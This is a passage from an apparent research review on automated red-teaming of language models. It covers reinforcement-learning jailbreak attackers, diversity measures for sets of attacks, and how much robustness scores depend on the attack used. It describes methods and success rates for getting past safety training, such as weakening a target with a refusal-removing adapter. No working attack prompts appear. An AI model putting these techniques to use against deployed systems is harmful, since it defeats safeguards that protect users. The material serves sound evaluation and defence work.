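Against two small models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses increased both the diversity of attacks and the number of toxic responses. Hong and colleagues think the attacker succeeded more often because it explored more. The entropy bonus did little by itself, and raising the randomness of the attacker's sampling helped less than rewarding novelty.

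They also reported 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama-2-7B, a model with safety training, but the examples they print cast doubt on that count. In one, the classifier assigns a 94% probability of toxicity to a reply explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor. An attacker with a novelty reward is rewarded for finding new classifier mistakes as well as new weaknesses in the target.

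Later tests of the novelty bonus went less well. In experiments by Beutel and colleagues, attackers trained with it succeeded 69% of the time on average, with wide variation between three training runs, and their prompts still looked much alike to human readers. Lee and colleagues found that it produced no successful prompts against Gemma-2B or Llama-2-7B. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past prompts encourage diversity early in training but lose their effect later. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights λ also need tuning, because a large novelty bonus can outweigh the reward for success.

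### Separating the goal from the tactic

A set of prompts can cover many harmful topics and still use one trick throughout. Beutel and colleagues therefore treated the two kinds of variety separately. A language model first generates a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target's response meets it. The attacker then receives one goal at a time and makes several attempts, seeing its earlier ones. The reward is a product:

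R = success × similarity to an example × diversity × brevity

The example is a simple, usually ineffective attack for the same goal, and using it keeps attacks on different goals distinct. The example counts only for the first attempt, and the diversity term only for later ones. Because the terms are multiplied together, the attacker cannot make up for a failed attack by making it unusual. The brevity term stops the attacker from adding irrelevant text to make an attack look different.

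To measure the tactic without the topic, Beutel and colleagues represent each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. They remove the part that lies in the directions spanned by the goals and compare what remains:

diversity = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt)

The table gives their results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Success is the share of prompts for which a moderation classifier flagged the response, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

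| Attacker | Success | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, with topic removed from the diversity reward | 79% | 0.48 |

Among the three attackers with generated goals, the more diverse ones succeeded less often, although the differences in success are within the variation between training runs. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked whether the response met the specific goal, the success rates for these three attackers were only 15%, 3% and 3%. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit any content that the moderation classifier would flag.

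No general classifier exists for prompt injections, so success was measured only by each goal's own question. Training on generated goals gave a 32% success rate, and several attempts raised it to 42%. The attacker whose diversity reward left out topic succeeded 35% of the time and had the most diverse style of the three trained attackers.

### Paying for variety only in attacks that work

Song and colleagues built on this in October 2026 with CoFiBreak, an attacker that writes all its turns of a conversation in advance. They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request and training compares each one with the group:

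A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. CoFiBreak uses a weighted sum of four such values, one for success and three for variety. An attack can earn the variety rewards only if its success score passes a threshold.

The coarse reward concerns strategies. A language model labels the strategies in each turn, and the attack earns

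−Σ p_k log q_k − 0.3 × (−Σ p_k log p_k)

where p_k is strategy k's share of the labels for this attack and q_k is its average share in the group. If 90% of a group's labels are strategy A and 10% are B, an attack that uses only A earns −log 0.9, or 0.11, and one that uses only B earns −log 0.1, or 2.3. The last part of the formula favours attacks that concentrate on few strategies.

An attacker could earn the coarse reward while reusing the same persona or output format in every attack. The two fine rewards therefore compare embeddings from which the information that identifies the request has been removed. One measures the distance to the most similar attack in the group, and the other measures the distance to similar attacks from earlier in training.

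The attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. The AdvBench test used the whole list, including the 80% the attacker had trained on, so HarmBench provides the cleaner comparison. The main baseline is SEMA, an earlier attacker trained for success alone. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of HarmBench requests on which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Diversity |
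|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 98.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 0.363 |
| SEMA | 98.1% | 24.5% | 23.3% | 0.197 |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 40.9% | 18.2% | 0.316 |

Variety did not lower the attack success rate on the training target, and it came with much higher success on the two unseen targets. The exception was GPT-5-mini on AdvBench, where SEMA reached 26.9% and CoFiBreak 20.0%. Song and colleagues also counted strategies using a separate list of 397 that they had not used in training. For the same number of successful attacks, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA on three unseen models.

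Smaller experiments, with 30 requests and five attacks on each, suggest when variety does reduce success. The full system succeeded with 67% of single attacks. Removing the coarse reward lowered this to 57%, and removing the fine rewards lowered it to 60%. Diversity fell in both cases. Removing the success threshold raised diversity from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut the success rate to 41%. Roughly doubling the weight of the variety rewards reduced the share of requests for which at least one of five attacks worked from 93% to 73%. In these tests, variety rewards improved the attacker as long as they were moderate and went only to attacks that worked.

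### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another remedy changes what the attacker learns to do with its rewards. Lee and colleagues used generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce each prompt with probability

π(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the attacker in the example would choose A 55% of the time and B 45%. Training minimises a loss that is zero when the equation holds:

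L = (log [Z × π(x) / R(x)])²

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the training learns an estimate of Z as well.

The reward combines the average log-probability that the response is toxic with the probability that the original model would write the prompt:

R(x) = exp(average log p_toxic / β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

The constants β and γ set how strongly the attacker prefers the best prompts. If A and B had toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and were equally natural, A would get 55% of the probability at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.1 and practically all of it at β = 0.01. Proportional sampling can therefore still collapse onto a few prompts if the reward is too steep.

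GFlowNet training by itself found few successful attacks against models with safety training, and only 12% of its prompts worked on Gemma-2B. Lee and colleagues then collected the effective, natural-sounding prompts it had found during training and taught a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them all equally. In a comparable run, this second step took about two hours, after nearly two days of GFlowNet training. The new attacker succeeded with 85% of its prompts on Gemma-2B, 13 points below the collapsed attacker. On the ten other models, it succeeded with 23% to 77% of its prompts and beat the collapsed attacker on all but Mistral-7B.

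*DiveR-CT* argues that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) add that GFlowNet training is unstable and that noisy rewards speed up its collapse. They avoid estimating the normalizing constant Z by comparing prompts in pairs, since Z cancels out of the ratio π(x)/π(x′) = R(x)/R(x′). They also mask unreliable rewards and add a term that keeps the attacker from settling on gibberish.

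### Reserving a place for each kind of attack

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, prevent a single attack from taking over by keeping an archive. It is a grid with ten categories of risk on one side and ten styles of attack on the other, and each cell holds one prompt. The method needs no training of the attacker and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the archive at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
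2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk and style.
3. A filter discards the result if it is too similar to the prompt it came from.
4. The target responds, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. The prompt with the more harmful response keeps the cell.

A prompt can replace only another prompt in the same cell of the archive, so even an excellent role-play attack cannot replace the best attack based on misspellings. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archives for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B worked, as did 98% of those for Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

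The grid alone did not guarantee variety, because one prompt with small changes can fit many cells. Removing the similarity filter raised the share of prompts that worked against Llama-2-7B from 92% to 99%, but it also raised a score for shared wording, whose maximum is 1, from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on 100 specific behaviours, using the same model to write the prompts for both. According to one safety classifier, Rainbow Teaming elicited 41 of the behaviours with 1,000 prompts, while PAIR elicited 11 with 2,000. Under the benchmark's own classifier, the totals were only seven for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR. Rainbow Teaming did better under both, but its measured success depended heavily on the classifier.

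Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (Wang et al., 2025) combines the idea with reinforcement learning and, according to Song and colleagues, trains separate attackers for different strategies. Both methods depend on the chosen categories, since a kind of attack without its own category must compete with the others in its group.

### Learning which tactics to combine

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the attacker model unchanged and trains a small network to choose its instructions. The instructions combine items from about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics that other researchers had collected from the internet. For each attempt, the system draws 500 random combinations, and the network estimates a mean reward and an uncertainty (standard deviation) for each. The system then scores each combination by sampling from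 a normal distribution with those values, and uses the one with the highest score. An untested combination has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen even when its estimated reward is modest. The network learns from each result, and the system never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

A setting called λ scales the uncertainty. Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory version with high λ, a more aggressive version with low λ, and WildTeaming, an earlier method that combines requests and tactics at random. Each method made 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B.

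| Method | Successful attempts | Different requests among successes | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Exploratory | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The exploratory version's success rate rose without its attacks becoming noticeably more repetitive. The aggressive version's success rate rose far more, but its attacks became more alike as it concentrated on the target's weak spots. The pattern was the same on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B.

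On HarmBench, with up to 150 attempts per behaviour, the aggressive version broke 93.4% of behaviours on Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 24.4% for Rainbow Teaming. Zymet and colleagues took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. Their system also started with thousands of known tactics, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo has to discover its own.

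### When almost every attempt fails

All the remedies that use reinforcement learning need some successful attacks to learn from. If the target refuses everything, every prompt scores zero and training has no basis for favoring one over another. If one prompt then succeeds, it may be the only one that training can reinforce.

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, address this by making the target easier at first. They train an adapter, a small set of changes ΔW to the target's weights W₀, that removes most refusals. The attacker then faces a series of targets with weights

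W = W₀ + α × ΔW

Training starts at α = 1, where the target rarely refuses, and lowers α by one step whenever the attacker's average score reaches a threshold. At α = 0, the target is the original model. Only the attacker learns, whereas self-play also trains the target.

The researchers chose requests about chemical weapons, explosives and drugs that had resisted thousands of attempts by an untrained attacker. A response counted as a success only if it met every criterion of a technical rubric. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the curriculum raised the success rate per attempt to between 26% and 61% on four requests. Direct training succeeded on one of the four, in 16% of attempts, and the success rate stayed near zero with an existing method that calculates a substitute reward from a weakened target. On Gemma 4 31B, the curriculum's success rates ranged from under 1% to 50%, and some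 training runs failed completely.

The ranking changed when a single attacker trained on eight requests together. On 39 new requests, the substitute reward scored highest, with 60% on Gemma and 63% on GPT-OSS. The curriculum reached 44% and 54%, and direct training reached 7% and 56%. A mixture of easy and hard requests may itself act as a curriculum, because what the attacker learns on the easy ones helps with the hard ones.

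The curriculum helps the attacker find a first success but does not keep its attacks varied afterwards. The reward is the judge's score with the usual KL penalty, so an attacker that reaches the original target may still settle on one prompt. A tester who wants variety would have to add one of the other remedies.

### Learning during the attack

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the attacker during the attack. It divides 120 attempts on a behaviour into rounds. After each round, it scores the responses and updates a small adapter on the attacker, so the next round's prompts come from a changed model. It resets the adapter before the next behaviour.

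Red-TTT rewards the best sample because a behaviour counts as broken if any of the 120 attempts succeeds. An attacker whose prompts all draw half-helpful replies has a good average and breaks nothing, while one with 119 refusals and one full success has a poor average and breaks the behaviour. The update therefore uses exponential weights:

w_i = e^(b × r_i) / Σ e^(b × r_j)  and  A_i = w_i − 1/n

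Here r_i is the score of attempt i, and n is the number of attempts in the update. The value of b grows from round to round, so the updates start broad and become more selective.

Suppose four attempts score 0, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.75, so GRPO would make both attempts that scored 2 more likely. With b = 2, the exponential rule gives A values of −0.25, −0.14, −0.14 and +0.54, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. Red-TTT also keeps the best prompts from earlier rounds in later updates, because the updated attacker might not write them again.

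Hu and colleagues tested Red-TTT, which updates the attacker, on HarmBench with three starting attackers and four targets. The baseline drew 120 prompts from the same attacker without updating it. Red-TTT raised the average share of behaviours attacked successfully from 55.9% to 72.4%.

| Target | Without updates | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.8% | 63.2% |
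| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.2% | 63.7% |

It improved all 12 combinations by between 9 and 23 points, including those whose attacker had already been trained with reinforcement learning. In one combination on Llama-3-8B, the unchanged attacker needed about 17 times as many attempts to match it. Replacing the exponential weights with GRPO's rule in that combination reduced the ASR from 66% to 50%, almost the same as with no updates. The classifier that judged the final results also supplied part of the reward, but a separate judge ranked the methods in the same order.

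Red-TTT is designed to concentrate on whatever works for each behaviour. Hu and colleagues tried rewarding diversity within each round but dropped the reward because the prompts remained just as similar. Resetting the adapter between behaviours keeps a prompt that worked on one from dominating the next, but the method gives little indication of how many other kinds of attack would have worked on the same behaviour.

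## How is the diversity of a set of attacks measured?

The diversity scores in the training experiments above come from several different formulas, and a set of attacks can score high on one and low on another. Attacks can vary in four ways:

- Wording is the choice of words, which can change while the request and the trick stay the same.
- Topic is the kind of harmful help that the prompt asks for.
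- Tactic is the way the prompt tries to avoid a refusal, such as a story, a claim of authority or an encoding.
- The failure exploited is the weakness in the target that lets the attack succeed.

A hundred paraphrases of one role-play prompt may all test a single weakness, while a story, an encoded request and a claim of authority may test three. But if the target fails for the same reason each time, those three also test only one weakness, and nobody can tell this from reading the prompts.

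### Word overlap

Self-BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, measures how many of a prompt's short word sequences also appear in the other prompts of the set. Researchers usually report 1 − self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more variety.

Diversity scores based on word sequences capture wording and little else. In an experiment in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers wrote sets of sentences with varied wording but either similar or different content. The scores were near their maximum for both kinds of set. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of such scores drops sharply on low-quality text, sometimes below 40%. This makes them a poor measure of diversity for attacks like Best-of-N, because each random misspelling counts as a new word.

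Researchers still use self-BLEU partly out of habit. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) keeps a single-word version as its main score to match earlier work. *VERA-V* (2025) reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 and low overlap with the attacker's instructions, and concludes that its attacker "generates novel adversarial strategies". Neither number can show that the strategies are novel, because an attacker could get both by rewording one strategy.

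### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings are meant to capture meaning, so paraphrases should lie close together. The usual score is the average distance over all pairs of prompts:

diversity = average of [1 − cos(x_i, x_j)]

Here x_i and x_j are the embeddings of two prompts, and their cosine is close to 1 when the texts are similar.

However, embeddings mostly reflect topic rather than attack strategy. Song and colleagues compared prompts for 50 AdvBench requests. With one embedding model, prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Across two embedding models and two lists of strategies, the request mattered 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as the strategy.

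A varied list of requests can therefore make a repetitive attacker look diverse. On AdvBench, the diversity score of the attacker ADV-LLM fell from 0.30 to 0.004 when Song and colleagues removed the information that identifies the request. AutoDAN-Turbo and CoFiBreak both scored 0.37 before this correction, but 0.24 and 0.36 after it. The corrected score somewhat favours CoFiBreak, because its training rewarded distance between embeddings corrected in the same way.

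The length of the attacks also affects measured diversity. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker three times, rewarding only success. The average distance between attacks on the same behaviour fell to 60–64% of its starting value, while success on the first attempt rose from at most 4% of behaviours to 58–81%. But the attacks had also grown longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared pairs of similar length, the distance fell only to 67–72% of its starting value, so the attacks had still become less diverse, but probably by less than the first figures suggested.

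Two of these runs ended with almost the same embedding score but used very different tactics. In one, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing. In the other, four tactics each accounted for 17% to 32%. The tactic labels came from an automatic comparison with short descriptions, and no person checked them. Counting near-duplicates would not have revealed the difference either. At a similarity cut-off of 0.95, only 13% to 21% of the final attacks were near-duplicates, and Tava notes that paraphrases of one template can fall below the cut-off.

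### An effective number of different attacks

An average distance also gives little idea of how many kinds of attack a set contains. If 100 prompts divide evenly into ten groups, with identical prompts inside each group and no similarity between groups, the average distance is 0.91. Doubling the number of groups to twenty raises it only to 0.96.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles in this case, from 10 to 20. For n prompts, the calculation starts with a table K that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for a prompt compared with itself. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1. The eigenvalues show how the set divides among independent directions of variation, and the score is

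Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

where a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum. Take four prompts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by four turns every 1 into ¼. Each two-by-two block of quarters has eigenvalues ½ and 0, so the whole matrix has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The sum is −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and the Vendi score is exp(log 2) = 2, which means the four prompts count as two.

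The score also depends on how evenly the prompts are divided among distinct kinds. A set with 99 copies of one prompt and one different prompt scores only 1.06. This low score is misleading for a robustness test, because the different prompt may elicit harmful behaviours that the other 99 cannot.

The user must also choose the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng present this as a strength, since it lets the user define the kind of diversity that matters, but a poor choice can reverse which of two sets scores as more diverse. Suppose 100 prompts share a request and a strategy, and every pair has a similarity of 0.717, the average that Song and colleagues measured for such prompts. Their Vendi score is 6.6. Three prompts with the same request but three different strategies, at the measured average of 0.649, score 2.0. If similarity were instead 1 for prompts with the same strategy and 0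 for prompts with different ones, the 100 prompts would score 1 and the three prompts would score 3.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based diversity measures on sets of 10,000 items in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. On Wikipedia sentences, the best measure was Graph Entropy, which treats the items as a network. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance did much worse, though its results varied with the embedding model, and the researchers advise against using it. The categories were topics, so the measures may rank differently when the categories are attack tactics.

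### Clusters and categories

Another approach is to sort the prompts into groups and count the groups. A clustering algorithm does this by grouping prompts whose embeddings are close together. The count depends on how close they have to be, rising from one cluster for all the prompts to nearly one per prompt as the limit gets stricter.

A person or a model can instead label each attack using a taxonomy, a fixed list of risks or tactics. The simplest score is the share of categories with at least one attack. Other scores use p_k, the share of attacks in category k. The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ p_k², is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks have different labels. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for prompt injection, calculates this index and an entropy score separately for the harm an attack causes, the method it uses and where it is hidden. An attacker that hides one kind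 of instruction in many places would score high only for where the attacks are hidden.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) labels attacks using a set of 35 tactics and reports the effective number of tactics, 2^H, where H is the entropy of the labels in bits. The effective number was 4.6 for the attacker it proposes and 1.9 for the comparison attacker. This is better evidence than word overlap that the proposed attacker used more than one approach.

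An attacker with more successful attacks has more chances to use a rare tactic, so a fair count of strategies has to adjust for the number of attacks. For their count of 397 strategies, Song and colleagues used rarefaction, a method from ecology. They shuffled the order of each attacker's successful attacks 80 times, counted how many strategies had appeared after each number of attacks, and averaged those counts across the shuffles.

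A taxonomy includes only the differences that its makers thought of. A new tactic gets the nearest existing label or none, and a broad label such as "role play" can cover attacks that work for different reasons. Sorting the same prompts by Tava's seven labels and by Song's 397 would give very different estimates of their diversity.

### Which kind of diversity bears on robustness?

New wording and new tactics lower measured robustness only if they elicit behaviours that the earlier attacks did not. The list of behaviours being tested mostly fixes the topics in advance. Measured robustness therefore depends directly on the diversity of the model's failures, which a tester can measure only by running the attacks.

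*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) does this for computer programs. It measures how similar the programs are as text, then separately compares the tests they fail with the overlap expected by chance. The same calculation works for attacks. If two attacks break F₁ and F₂ of T behaviours independently, then on average

expected overlap = F₁ × F₂ / T

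Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 behaviours and another breaks 30. By chance they would share 12, so the second attack would add 18 new ones. If they share 28, the second attack adds only 2, however different the prompts look.

A large overlap does not prove that two attacks exploit the same weakness, since some behaviours may be easy to elicit with any attack. *Auto-RT* (2025) tests this more directly by defending the target against a first round of strategies and then measuring how often later attacks succeed. Attacks that still work after this defence probably exploit a different weakness.

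Text-based scores would still be useful if they predicted new failures, because they take much less compute than running every attack. To test whether they do, a researcher could build many sets of attacks with the same size, budget, average success rate and prompt length, and run them all on the same behaviours. The researcher would then measure each set's union coverage, which is the number of behaviours that at least one of its attacks breaks. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this measure to the settings of a single attack. If the scores predict new failures, sets with higher scores should have higher coverage, including on targets that were not used to choose the score.

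Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped a network's errors by probable cause and found that one diversity score, geometric diversity, rose with the number of distinct faults. But *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that diversity was a weak guide to errors caused by small changes to an input, and that scores aimed directly at likely errors did better. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (2026) compared seven generators of attacks on databases and found no significant positive link between any of six diversity scores and attack success.

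Song and colleagues published figures that allow a rough check of whether more diverse jailbreak attackers succeed more often. For ten attackers on AdvBench, they report diversity, measured with topic removed, and the share of requests for which at least one of ten attacks succeeded. The rank correlation between the two is −0.13 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.36 on GPT-5-mini and 0.45 on Claude Opus 4.6, but with only ten attackers, none of these is distinguishable from zero. TROJail, a trained attacker, had the second-highest diversity but succeeded on 11% of requests on Claude, while SEMA had the second-lowest and succeeded on 24%. The attackers also differ in skill, so diversity might still help when skill is equal, but a high diversity score alone is not evidence that a test was thorough.

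### Policies instead of example requests

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) define harm by written policies rather than a fixed list of requests, using the 14 categories of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. The attacker receives a policy, such as the one on violent crime, and may seek any response that violates it. The researchers argue that a fixed list cannot cover every risk, goes out of date when the rules change, and may end up in a model's safety training, in which case better refusals would reflect memorisation.

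The basic attacker is Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which is given no list of jailbreak strategies. It writes thousands of prompts for each policy, and the target answers each one five times. A prompt counts as successful only if Llama Guard flags all five answers. Hu and colleagues then calculate three scores.

1. Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts are distinct successes. A prompt is distinct if its similarity to every earlier success, measured by shared pairs of neighbouring tokens, is below one third.
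2. Diversity is the number of topics among up to 1,000 successes, averaged over the policies. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, and the score adds the number of clusters to the number of prompts that fit in none.
3. Fidelity measures resemblance to real users' prompts. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. The model here is GPT-2, trained further on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats.

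fidelity = average over policies of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts)

A fidelity of 0.5 means, roughly, that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones.

The team also trained the attacker to prefer successful prompts to unsuccessful ones. To increase diversity, they removed the most similar successes from the training data. To increase fidelity, they added pairs of successful prompts in which the preferred one had lower perplexity. The target was Llama-3.1-8B.

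| Attacker | Coverage | Success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to change topic | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards real prompts | 57.1% | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied successes | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes, with fidelity pairs | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
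| Trained on varied successes, with fidelity pairs | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone raised coverage from nine policies to 13 but reduced the number of topics and the fidelity. Removing similar examples almost doubled the number of topics, but lowered coverage by one policy and success by about four points. The resulting attacker still beat the untrained one on every score.

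The training also helped on policies the attacker had not been trained on. Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on the nine policies it had covered before training and held out the other five. Success rates rose two- to fourfold on both groups, but using more than 3,000 training examples per policy made results on the held-out policies worse.

The basic method also did well on ordinary lists of requests. It generated 1,000 prompts for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours, chose the best 30 by trying them on small open models, and broke 99.5% of the behaviours on GPT-4o and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human reviewers checked 199 behaviours broken on GPT-4o or Claude and confirmed all of them. On newer models, the success rate ranged from 14% on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort to 95.5% on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, with 70.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

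The policy scores need more caution. Reviewers found a harmful answer for only 118 of 140 prompts that Llama Guard had counted as successful. Coverage is also a much looser standard than measured robustness, since a policy counts as uncovered even with 900 successes in 10,000 prompts. The diversity score clusters whole prompts by their embeddings, which mostly reflect topic, so all 321 topics could use the same kind of story. The number of topics also changes with the clustering limit, although the attacker trained for diversity had the highest count at every limit the team tried.

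### Do unusual prompts count?

An attacker can raise its diversity score by writing prompts that no real person would send. Beutel and colleagues similarly argue that short, simple attacks are more valuable to find because real people are more likely to discover them. A developer with limited time might reasonably fix those first.

How much the objection matters depends on what the test is for. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting data for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will break its rules in ordinary use. A strange prompt that nobody sends should count for almost nothing in that last estimate, but it counts in full in a test of robustness to a determined attacker if it fits the stated access and budget, because such an attacker cares only whether the prompt works. GCG's suffixes, for example,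 look like gibberish, but anyone can copy a published one.

Fidelity is also a poor measure of what real attackers send. ShareGPT contains mostly ordinary conversations, so prompts that resemble those of ordinary users score higher. An encoded request has high perplexity even if attackers use that encoding every day, so a tester who selected for fidelity would tend to discard it.

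## How much does a model's score depend on the attack used?

To measure how much the attack matters, a tester has to keep the requests, the judge and the target's settings the same and change only the attack. Mazeika and colleagues made a large comparison this way in 2024. On GPT-4 Turbo, the average success rate was 2.6% for jailbreaks written by people, 22.3% for GCG suffixes found on open models, and 58.5% for TAP prompts found on another model. On a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, human-written jailbreaks succeeded 2.8% of the time and plain requests 33%, so the jailbreaks made refusal more likely. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model. All the open models were vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack in the test exceeded 5% on Claude 2.

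### Thirty attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models. All the tests used requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. ASR here means the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within its usual budget. It varied widely, as the results for three of the models show.

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest | Highest | Measured robustness against all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
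| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | at most 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% | at most 18% |

The limits in the last column come from each model's most successful attack. On GPT-5.1, that attack alone leaves only 6% of the requests unbroken, although one might expect about 70% from the mean ASR. The share left unbroken by all 30 attacks may be even lower. Calculating it requires knowing which requests each attack broke, and Fang and colleagues give only the totals.

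On GPT-OSS-120B, 15 of the 30 attacks never succeeded, and only five succeeded on at least 20% of requests. Mousetrap, which makes the model decode a disguised request in several steps, succeeded on 82% of requests. RTS, which presents the request as part of a report to analyse, succeeded on 51%. Without those two attacks, the mean success rate would fall from 9.1% to 5.0%.

A small test could easily have missed both. If a tester picked five of the 30 attacks at random, the chance of leaving out both Mousetrap and RTS would be

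(25 × 24) / (30 × 29) = 69%

The chance of picking none of the five attacks that reached 20% would be 37%. A tester who picked none of them would report only success rates below 20%, for a model that fails 82% of the time against an attack they did not try.

Thirteen of the 30 attacks had success rates of at least 70% on six or more of the ten models. Others depended heavily on the target model. One variant of JAIL-CON, which has the model work on two tasks at once, had a success rate of 100% on Qwen3-14B and 94% on GPT-5.1, but 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. The success rate of EquaCode, which turns the request into an equation and a piece of code, ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

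### The best search and the best carrier

Searches that learn from the target's replies had the highest mean attack success rate across all ten models, at 60.3%. They did better than random sampling on GPT-4 (71.5% versus 45.0%) but worse on GPT-5.1 (26.8% versus 50.9%).

Carriers varied even more. Formal wrappers, such as code and database queries, did best overall at 66.0%, while rewording did worst at 39.3%. But formal wrappers averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 and only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who chose formal wrappers for their overall results would have judged GPT-OSS-120B almost unbreakable.

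Some of these averages cover very few attacks. Only five attacks use random sampling, and two of those are variants of JAIL-CON, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average 23.5%, slightly below the attacks that learn from replies. JAIL-CON therefore accounts for the reversal on GPT-5.1, which is only weak evidence about random sampling in general.

The same two variants skew the results for carriers. Fang and colleagues class them as obfuscation, a category that averaged only 26.0% on GPT-5.1. The other nine obfuscation attacks averaged about 11%. A tester who skipped obfuscation because of its low average would have missed the attack that succeeded on the most requests.

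The comparison has other limits. Each attack ran with its default settings, which for 28 of the 30 came from published tests on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Some attacks may have scored zero on GPT-OSS-120B only because nobody had adjusted them to that model. The budgets also differed, with PAIR using far more tokens per request than EquaCode. Near-duplicates in AdvBench may have inflated some success rates. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are more useful as evidence of how uneven a model's robustness can be than as a guide to current products.

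Using one judge throughout keeps the comparison consistent, but a different judge might have ranked the models differently. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 fixed prompts to each of seven small open models and judged the replies in two ways. A rule that looked for refusal phrases gave Llama-3.1-8B an attack success rate of 40.8%, the highest of the seven, while a language model that read the replies gave it 18.4%, the second lowest.

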